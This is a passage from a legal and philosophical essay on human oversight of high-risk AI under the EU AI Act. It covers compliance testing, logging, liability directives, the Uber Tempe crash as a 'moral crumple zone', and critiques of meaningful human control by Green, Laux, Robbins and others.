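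The rest of the guide covers organisation. The provider supplies an interface that technical and non-technical staff can understand, and guidance on governing the system in use. The deployer adapts that guidance to its own structure, brings together managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, reassesses the risks regularly, and trains everyone who works with the system. AESIA wants people evaluated after the training to check that they have absorbed it. The system should record what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did.

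The deployer also decides how much autonomy to give the system. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. It is wary of letting the system act first and having someone review the action later, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. Validating every action is sensible for insulin, where a doctor can look at one patient's dose with some care, but less convincing for 600 CVs in a day. In Dratsch's study, radiologists validated every rating, and most of them still approved most of the wrong ones.

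The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help a company show that it complies. Most are manuals, requirements and descriptions of procedures. One manual describes the forced-error mode, but no document on the list records how overseers performed in it, so a company could complete the list without ever switching the mode on.

### A standard still in preparation

Following the Spanish guide does not give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management for organisations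 that provide AI systems had been published by then. The others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

A quality-management standard can help a provider organise its work, for example by making someone responsible for testing the interface, but it cannot replace a standard on what overseers must be able to do. Until the oversight standard is published and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, each provider will have to work out for itself what "effectively" means and be ready to defend its interpretation. Corrêa and colleagues note that an international guideline on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. It could be useful as advice, but it would not create a presumption of compliance.

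The AI Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. National authorities are likely to follow any interpretation the Commission gives in them. But a provider that relied on the guidelines would still have to show that its own system complied, and the Court of Justice could interpret the requirements differently.

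The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the Joint Research Centre's experiment as a contribution to future standards, and calls for guidance on when to override an AI and for continuous monitoring of the outcomes. Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies have to keep their knowledge up to date. This would prevent the standard from tying companies to today's remedies, but it would be a heavy burden for small companies, which would have to assess research in a field where researchers disagree even about whether explanations help. Laux and Ruschemeier's alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified, would be easier to use.

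### Checklists and trials

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes: an auditor working through a checklist, and researchers observing real overseers at work to measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

Checklists are inexpensive to use and familiar from product safety. Langer and colleagues give three sample items: the overseer has been made aware of their tendency to over-trust the AI, has received adequate training that enables them to understand its capacities and limitations, and has a stop button. An auditor can quickly check for the button. Awareness is harder to verify, because a signed form shows only that someone informed the overseer. Training is also hard to verify, because the auditor must decide what counts as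 "adequate" and whether the training "enables" understanding. Langer and colleagues also note that items could be added indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and that a company could satisfy every item even if its oversight did nothing to reduce risk.

Trials test whether overseers can do what the law expects, but they need people who know how to design and interpret experiments. The results may not hold in another workplace, or after a software update or a change of staff, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the trials. Langer and colleagues also think that reliable conclusions, for example about which explanations help overseers, may require combining many studies.

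A trial can mislead if it counts only the errors the overseer catches. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that it must also measure whether people leave correct output alone. Suppose the garden centre's tool ranks 600 applicants and gets 30 of them badly wrong. A recruiter who corrects 24 of the 30 looks very effective. But if she also changes one in ten of the 570 correct results for the worse, she adds 57 errors, and the company ends up with 63 wrong results instead of 30. She might still be serving the purpose of Article 14 if the 24 were cases of unlawful discrimination and the 57 were trivial, so someone has to decide in advance how much each kind of error matters.

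Even her success rate of 80% is uncertain, because it is based on only 30 errors. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. To narrow this range, the company would have to plant more errors or test her for longer. Planting more has a disadvantage, because someone who has just seen ten mistakes in an hour will be on the lookout for the next.

The trial needs to record the overseer's own judgement before she sees the AI's, to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, describes a measure that counts how often people switch from a correct first answer to the system's wrong one. If the recruiter would have rejected a good applicant anyway, agreeing with the tool's low score is a mistake but not evidence of automation bias.

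The table sorts the questions that an inspector might ask about the garden centre.

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the stop button freeze the batch before any rejections go out? | A checklist, if the inspector also presses the button |
| Has the company appointed an overseer and given her authority to change rankings? | A checklist |
| Does the manual state what the tool ignores and which files it misreads? | A checklist |
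| Does the system record both its own ranking and her final decision? | A checklist |
| Does she understand the tool's limitations? | A trial with cases that her training did not cover |
| Does she catch wrong rankings and leave correct ones alone? | A trial with planted errors |
| Can she still do so at the end of a full day at normal speed? | A trial under ordinary working conditions |
| Does the warning about automation bias make any difference? | A trial that compares overseers with and without it |
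| Does she override the tool when her manager wants vacancies filled quickly? | Monitoring of her real decisions over time |

A checklist suits questions about what the company has provided, but not questions about what the overseer does with it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a trial where the checklist gives no clear result. For the middle rows of the table, a checklist can never give a clear result, so at least a small trial would have to be routine. The forced-error mode would make this affordable. A provider could test a sample of typical overseers before selling the system, and each deployer could run a shorter version with its own staff.

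Some questions remain difficult even in a good trial because people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider considers its hiring tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but the difference is only one person. An overseer may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong, and EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, does not adopt the 80% figure. Counting her decision as a failure in the trial would mean judging her by the provider's definition of fairness.

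Uncertainty about the standard also affects enforcement. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", because a company can always claim afterwards that its arrangements were the best available. Small businesses may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell whether they would comply.

An authority will also find it hard to prove a breach of Article 14(4)(b). A single bad decision rarely shows automation bias, because the overseer may simply have agreed with the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the company told its overseers and the times recorded for each decision. If the garden centre's logs showed 600 approvals four seconds apart, the authority could conclude without an experiment that the recruiter wasn't reading the CVs, but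 if they were 48 seconds apart, it would need more evidence than the logs.

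## Who answers after harm

An inspector may be able to tell from the garden centre's logs that the recruiter wasn't reading the CVs, but not whether she knew that the tool misses the second page of some CVs, or whether it ever occurred to her that a rejected applicant might blame her. The tracing condition depends on these two things, which also help to settle whether others can fairly blame someone after the harm.

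### Traceability without tracing

Engineers and lawyers use the similar word "traceability" for records that let people reconstruct what a system did. Such records are neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the tracing condition. Suppose a hospital has second-by-second records of every dose an insulin pump proposed. The system still fails the condition if nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer both knows when the pump's readings become unreliable and expects to answer for the results. A small clinic with poor records may meet it if its only doctor knows the pump's weaknesses and accepts that her patients may hold her responsible.

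Records still help, because without them it is hard to prove what anyone knew. Bonnefon and colleagues noted that another EU expert group, on AI liability, had suggested an obligation of "logging by design". The AI Act now includes such an obligation, and EU law has several other ways to establish what went wrong or compensate the victim.

| Device | What it requires | Who owes it, and to whom | Does it identify a person? |
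|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Automatic records of events, kept for at least six months | Provider and deployer keep them; authorities can ask for access | Only in remote biometric identification |
| Technical documentation | Records of design choices, tests and limitations, kept for ten years | Provider, to authorities | Yes, those who sign test reports |
| Right to an explanation | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer, to the affected person | No |
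| Incident report | A report, an investigation and corrective action | Provider, to authorities | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for damage from a defective product | Manufacturer or another company in the supply chain, to the injured person | No, usually only a company |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Disclosure of evidence, and easier proof in claims based on fault | The defendant, to the claimant | Possibly, but a company's fault would do |

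### What the provider writes down

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires logs that provide "a level of traceability of the functioning" suited to the system's purpose. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system. They must record who verified a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification. After a false match on a station camera, investigators can therefore learn from the log who verified the match, but not what those people understood about the software's errors.

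The technical documentation contains more about human choices. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to record its key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the system's foreseeable unintended outcomes. For the garden centre's tool, this file should show that somebody decided to score only qualifications and retail experience, and why. An engineer could use it to give the kind of explanation that Recommendation 18 of the 2020 expert report called for. The provider must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A signature identifies a person, but the signer may have understood one test and little else about the system.

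Article 17 comes closest to tracing on the provider's side. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the provider's quality management system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for everything from design to incident reporting. The framework therefore identifies who is responsible, at least by role, but narrows recognition of responsibility to what the employer expects. An engineer who reads it may not realise that people outside the company could blame her. Article 17 also does not require the person with a given responsibility to understand the system.

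The person who signs the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act must give their name and function. But the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility", so the signatory could be a director who has never used the software.

None of these documents goes to the rejected applicant. The provider keeps them for the authorities, which must treat them as confidential.

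These duties, like Article 14, do not apply to automated vehicles. Vehicle law separately requires event data recorders, which provide traceability because their data can establish how fast a car was going and whether the automation was on.

### What the rejected applicant can ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, including those used to manage road traffic.

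Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Data-protection law already covers the garden centre's 360 unread applications, so the article matters mainly to the 240 applicants whose CVs the recruiter looked at. How far it helps them depends on how much the tool influenced her. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describes a decision "based mainly upon" the output. If the recruiter read a CV for two minutes and agreed with the tool for reasons of her own, her decision might not fit that description.

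Unlike the duty in the SCHUFA case, this one falls on the deployer, which may know less about the system than its developer. The garden centre could truthfully explain that the tool gave an applicant 62 points and that the recruiter followed the ranking, without knowing that the software had not read page two.

A company that must explain its decisions has some reason to employ a person who understands them, but it can also send everyone the same carefully worded letter, which need not mention any person.

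### Reporting an incident

The provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool could therefore cause a serious incident by unlawfully discriminating against women, but not by merely overlooking gardeners.

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report, 10 after a death, and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable because a software update could otherwise destroy the evidence.

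The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists ensuring accountability among the aims of reporting. The draft guidance itself (European Commission, 2025) concentrates on causation. A malfunction counts as a direct or indirect cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in that form without it. This test can establish that the software contributed to a death without establishing whether anyone knew it might. The provider also investigates its own product, so it has an interest in finding that the overseer should have intervened.

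artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies. But the duty to log and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, together with Article 14, so it is doubtful that the reporting duty or the right to an explanation has much practical effect yet.

### Companies that pay without being at fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985. A directive, unlike a regulation, takes effect through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, with drafts in twelve other states. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text mistakenly gave the date as 9 December (Baird, 2026).

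*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient who receives a dangerous dose from an insulin pump may be able to claim. Discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to a claim, so applicants rejected by a garden centre can't claim on those grounds alone.

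The Directive makes it easier for claimants to win such cases. The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company fails to comply. It also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Article 14 of the AI Act is arguably such a rule, so a court could presume that a pump without a stop function is defective.

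An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the AI Act may allow a hospital to delete the pump's logs after six months. A company may then have no logs to disclose when the person sues. The court may still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The Directive sometimes requires companies that had no part in the design to pay. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative. If there is neither, even the firm that stored and dispatched the pump may have to pay. Liability under the Directive therefore doesn't require anyone at the firm that pays to understand the pump or recognise their responsibility for it.

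It does give overseers some protection. A doctor's failure to notice a wrong dose does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability by printing "a doctor must check every dose" on the box. It may, however, be able to recover some of the money from the hospital, depending on national law.

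The protection is weaker when the overseer is injured, because a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Someone supervising an assisted-driving system who is looking away when it fails to detect a lorry could lose part of her claim, even though human-factors researchers would expect such a lapse in attention.

### The fault-based proposal that failed

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover harm caused by someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In certain cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI's output. Relevant faults included a provider's failure to design a system that people could effectively oversee and a deployer's failure to monitor the system as instructed.

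This proposal would have linked Article 14 directly to compensation, including for harms such as discrimination that the product directive doesn't cover. Courts would have had to ask what somebody had done wrong, which is closer to the tracing condition than asking whether a product was defective. But the claimant would not have needed to find an individual who understood the system, because a company could be at fault for leaving out a feature.

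In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and later did so. Fault-based claims now depend on national law. The victim usually has to prove the fault and its effect, although discrimination law can shift part of that burden to the employer.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

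One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, but an indicator light had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing.

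Elish accepts that operators make mistakes, and the Air France pilots made serious ones. She objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation when other people designed the situation in which the operators made them.

### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The vehicle was driving itself while an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise.

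The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. Once it identified the danger, it waited a second before acting, as Uber had intended, to avoid braking for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.

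Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone, though her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to it. The agency found that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The company could have checked recordings from a driver-facing camera, but rarely did.

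In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB reached these conclusions, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person charged, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had a clear task and, on the NTSB's account, neglected it. Santoni de Sio defends her more strongly, arguing that she lacked meaningful control. She could probably have prevented the crash by looking up, so she did have some control. But lapses like hers are predictable when one person watches a car that usually drives well. She was at fault, but she also took blame that belonged to the people who chose that arrangement.

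The crash also shows that a system can be highly traceable without meeting the tracing condition. Investigators knew what the software had computed at each moment, but it is much less clear whether anyone at Uber understood how the delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the single operator would work together, and knew that they might have to answer for it. The news site The Information reported that one manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives days before the crash to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents. He had seen part of the danger but lacked the authority to change the programme, which shows why Recommendation 19 calls for power as well as knowledge.

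### A name in the file

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, and companies will need to prove they have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends documenting a "named reviewer", that person's authority to decide, and what triggers an intervention.

This could easily produce a moral crumple zone. Suppose the garden centre discovers that its tool has discriminated for a year. The company's file contains the recruiter's name, her training certificate, a signed warning about automation bias and a log of every ranking she approved. The Act doesn't make her personally liable, but her employer could use the file to dismiss her, and a prosecutor could use a similar file against a nurse or a control-room operator. People may ask less about the provider's choices the more clearly the file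 shows that she could have intervened.

However, the same file can also protect her, because Article 26 requires the company to give her authority and support, and a log showing 48 seconds per applicant is good evidence that it gave her too little time. Vasquez had no equivalent rule to cite. Naming an overseer is therefore most dangerous for that person when the company records her duties and decisions but not her workload, her requests for help or the times a manager told her to hurry. The AI Act does not expressly require the company to record any of those last three.

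### Is compensation enough?

There is a good case for making companies pay for harm without suing or prosecuting individuals. The victim gets compensation without having to identify an engineer who made a mistake. There may be no such engineer, because many reasonable decisions can combine into a dangerous product. The company can insure itself, spread the cost over its customers and redesign the system. The European Union calls liability without fault the "sole means" of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly. Employees may also report problems more readily if they don't fear prosecution, which is part of the reasoning behind aviation's safety culture.

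But compensation leaves a culpability gap if somebody did act wrongly. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, long before the public knew about the delayed braking. The settlement did not require anyone at the company to explain or defend the decision to delay braking.

Bonnefon and colleagues argue that society should keep blaming people for harm insofar as doing so expresses justified feelings about a wrong, reinforces shared norms and, perhaps most importantly, reduces bad behaviour. They add that harm can damage trust when there is no one to explain it. These reasons support blaming the right people rather than punishing whoever happened to be nearest.

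The two positions are largely compatible. A manufacturer can pay at once while investigators take a year to find out whether anyone deserves blame, and the product directive leaves criminal law and other fault-based claims in place. Defenders of the two positions disagree mainly about whether liability alone changes behaviour enough. If a settlement costs less than a second operator in every test car, a company that considers only its costs will keep one operator. A manager who expects to explain that choice in public has another reason to hire a second, but only if she understands what one operator can't do alone.

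## Whether law should follow the philosophical conditions more closely

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a hiring tool to respond to anyone's reasons, nor does it require the recruiter who oversees the tool to know that others may hold her responsible. The legislators may have had good grounds for both omissions, since a sound condition in moral philosophy can be a poor legal duty. Some critics doubt that human oversight itself deserves the trust lawyers and philosophers place in it.

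### Duties that a company can know in advance

For a large company, the fine for breaching Article 14 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company facing such a fine ought to know beforehand what it has to do. It can't learn this from the tracking condition, which leaves open which people and which reasons are relevant. Suppose the Act required CV-ranking tools to respond to all relevant human reasons. One inspector might think that a garden centre's tool should reward gardening experience, and another that it should favour people who can walk to work. The provider wouldn't know which reasons counted until the authority fined it for missing one.

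A duty this open is also impossible to inspect, unlike a stop button, which an inspector can check in a minute. An inspector can test one reason at a time by comparing results for two CVs that differ in one respect, but reasons interact. For example, a gap in employment matters less if the applicant was looking after a child. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant give more than a million combinations to test.

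Product-safety law avoids the problem by leaving the detail to standards bodies. A committee of engineers can specify how a stop button must work, but it has no special authority to decide whose reasons count. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), warns that a standard meant for healthcare, policing and education may work in one field and mean almost nothing in another. She also argues that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time. She is criticising the existing Act, which she thinks already demands too much, but a general duty of responsiveness would be vaguer than anything in Article 14.

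One can also defend the narrow list of protected interests. A garden centre hiring gardeners can buy a different tool, but a rejected applicant has no say in the choice. The law therefore protects the applicant's health, safety and fundamental rights and leaves the employer's preferences to the market.

These arguments weigh strongly against a duty to respond to every relevant reason, but much less against a duty to respond to a few reasons specified in law. EU vehicle rules already take the second approach for safety and traffic law. The arguments also don't explain why the Act omits moral awareness, since Article 14(4)(b) already requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, even though an inspector can't see that awareness either. The promised certainty may not arrive anyway, because Laux and Ruschemeier expect harmonised standards to leave the hard normative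 questions open and give companies ample discretion.

### What a power to stop leaves undecided

Being able to stop a system, or override it in a particular case, doesn't let a person choose what it aims at. American courts, for example, use software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Judges may depart from the prediction, and they are supposed to weigh risk against other considerations. But Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight in simulated decisions. If the same happens in court, risk will matter more in sentencing even though no legislature decided that it should, and neither did the vendor, which chose only what to predict. The market can't correct this, because defendants can't take their cases to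 a court with different software.

Omitting moral awareness has a similar weakness. Authority and training may well make people aware that they are answerable, but Green also cites research in which automation reduced operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. Automation may therefore weaken the awareness that the legislators assumed overseers would have, and an overseer who doesn't regard the decisions as hers has little reason to complain that she has 48 seconds for each one.

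Simply telling her that she is responsible could make her position worse. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, says civil servants are set up for failure when they are formally accountable for decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore require systems to be designed so that a person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. A duty of awareness would need the same limit.

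### Oversight as a licence for bad systems

Ben Green mainly argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. He surveyed 23 passed or proposed laws, eight policy guidance documents and ten documents about controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a human must keep discretion. Seven, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, call for more than superficial human input. Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because most of the evidence suggests that human overseers are bad at judging when to override an algorithm.

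In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a tool called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it is not allowed to alter any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it raises all the court's worries about error and due process. Relying on judges' discretion eased those worries but did not improve the tool.

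Oversight can also move blame downwards. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, who became something like a moral crumple zone. He adds that even perfect overseers would not answer every objection. People who oppose facial recognition as a form of surveillance would still oppose an accurate version, and good oversight would make it harder for them to argue against using it at all.

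If Green is right, both sides of the dispute about narrowing trust human control too much. Defenders of Article 14 rely on someone who can stop the system, and defenders of the tracing condition rely on someone who understands it and accepts responsibility, but even a conscientious and well-informed person may fail to spot errors. Green's argument weakens the tracking condition less. When an algorithm leaves out something that ought to count, he wants the agency to change the algorithm or stop using it, and a defender of tracking would recommend the same.

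Green proposes that public bodies justify a system before they adopt it. Suppose a city parks department wants to buy the garden centre's ranking tool. The department would have to show in writing that this use of AI is not one that should be banned outright, as many think predictive policing should be. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Green would let a public body rely mainly on an algorithm only if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Hiring needs discretion because it involves conflicting goals, and this tool misses the second page of some CVs, so the department would have to leave hiring to people.

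If the provider repaired the tool, the department could consider using it as an aid. The department would first need experiments, ideally with laypeople and then with its own recruiters, showing that the tool improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

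Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, and to describe their oversight measures. The bodies don't have to show that those measures work, and they don't need anyone's approval.

Public approval can also fail, since a council may approve a bad system that mainly affects people with few votes. Green prefers to leave decisions to people where evidence is lacking, but this also preserves human mistakes, and he accepts that algorithms sometimes predict more accurately and fairly than officials. The evidence on oversight is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They also describe a design in which the AI proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system decides.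 Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, restricting people's choices in this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

### Overseeing the overseers

Johann Laux, who wrote about automation bias with Hannah Ruschemeier, agrees with Green that the remedy lies in how institutions are designed. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux wants to apply the same distrust to overseers, both the people who take part in decisions and the auditors who review them later, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He condenses Sztompka's democratic principles into six, applied here to a hiring tool.

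| Principle | Possible application | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The employer shows that its overseers are competent, with evidence where possible | People disagree about what a fair ranking is |
| Periodical mandates | The provider changes its auditors every few years | New auditors know the system less well |
| Collective decisions | Several people review the rankings | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
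| Limited competence of institutions | Auditors check the overseers, and rival auditors check them | Power may pass to a less capable body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can appeal or sue when oversight fails | They first need to learn how it failed |
| Transparency | The employer publishes how well its overseers perform | Laypeople may not be able to use the information |

Laux uses the principle of collective decisions to question the two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5). Two people can guard against one person's bad motives, but he thinks pooling judgements adds little accuracy until a group has a third member. Whether he is right depends on which errors matter. Suppose each verifier independently gets 20% of matches wrong. Requiring both to confirm a match cuts false confirmations from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of true matches rejected from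 20% to 36%. A majority vote of three brings both error rates down to about 10%. If the aim is to avoid arresting the wrong person, two people who must agree do better than three who vote. In practice, the gain from adding a second person will be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred face tend to make the same mistake.

Laux designed the six principles mainly for public institutions, and a garden centre with one recruiter could hardly adopt them all. Accountability supports tracing most, because overseers who face appeals have reason to realise that others may hold them responsible. Laux also raises the possibility of making overseers personally liable in sectors where they are not. That would make them aware of their responsibility, but it would expose the least powerful person involved to the greatest risk. None of the principles specifies which reasons the system itself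 must respond to.

### Too many meanings

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks people use "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, and he examines the phrase word by word. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must be sober or medically trained, or the control, which must be more than a button. It may also refer to what matters in life, such as judgements of what is good, which Robbins would not delegate to machines. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. For example, a cyclist who makes eye contact with a driver has some control over what happens next, and loses it when software is driving. Control may apply to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all.

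Robbins reads the tracking condition as requiring human-style control, which a machine could in principle exercise with no person involved in the particular decision. He is inclined to think this is neither possible nor desirable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing still requires a person who understands the system, though that person may be far away. Robbins wants to keep the phrase "meaningful human control", which he considers central to the ethics of AI, but he objects that designers and companies pick one of its meanings and neglect the rest.

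Jovana Davidovic, also a philosopher, puts the difficulty in the purpose of control. She distinguishes five purposes, and they call for different arrangements:

- For safety and precision, the human belongs wherever tests show the best results.
- Responsibility requires a clear assignment, which might even be arbitrary.
- On most accounts of dignity, a human must make the final decision to kill.
- Democratic engagement and consent require that affected people understand the system well enough to challenge it.
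- For the stability of an institution, the mere appearance of control may sometimes be enough.

Under the 2018 account, an arbitrary assignment of responsibility would not be enough, because the person might not understand the system. Davidovic's criticism applies better to the phrase "meaningful human control" alone than to Article 14, whose second paragraph states a purpose. Yet the aims within that purpose may conflict. Health and safety may favour keeping people out of a decision that the machine makes better, while human dignity, the first right in the EU's Charter, may favour keeping them in.

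Defenders of the phrase respond differently to the charge that it is vague. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needs further collective definition. That is a sensible way to begin treaty talks, but no company should face a fine under a definition that others are still negotiating. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, concede that the phrase's meaning is unsettled and try to define it. They give the human three roles: preventing a malfunction from causing harm, making it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensuring that people make the decisions that affect others' lives, bodies and property.

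Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer the reply most useful to a legislator. They propose adding a moral domain alongside the operational design domain that engineers already specify for an automated car. The operational design domain covers the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system can work. The moral domain would cover the situations in which it ought to operate and the values it must respect there. A provider could write such a specification and an inspector could read it, but it wouldn't settle who is entitled to choose the values.

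### Enqvist and Fink on Article 14

Two legal scholars find gaps in Article 14 without relying on the philosophical conditions. Enqvist's *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (2023) calls the Commission's proposal the first general and sharply worded oversight requirement in European law. She asks what is to be overseen, when and by whom, and finds the proposal's answers incomplete. She also warns against trusting providers too much to secure the infrastructure for oversight. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly settles who oversees, since it requires deployers to assign competent people. Her warning about providers still applies, because the Act lets them decide which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer.

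Fink's 2026 commentary organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Comprehension matches part of the tracing condition, but recognition of responsibility, another part of that condition, is not among the three. Environment, which would include time and workload, has no clear counterpart there, so on this point the law arguably improves on the philosophy.

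Fink wants legislators to define the goal of oversight in advance and give people tasks they do well. She thinks people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but good at giving those affected a hearing, which Leiden University calls providing the "ear". For the garden centre, that would mean less time approving scores and more time listening to applicants who contest them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Comprehensive Human Oversight Translational model* (2021), Fink had earlier welcomed the proposal's explicit mention of automation bias but thought more safeguards might be necessary. One example is a duty to explain how the decision-maker considered other information or other possible outcomes.

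### What amendments would cost

Legislators could bring the Act closer to the two conditions, or make its oversight more reliable, in several ways.

| Amendment | What it would add | Main cost |
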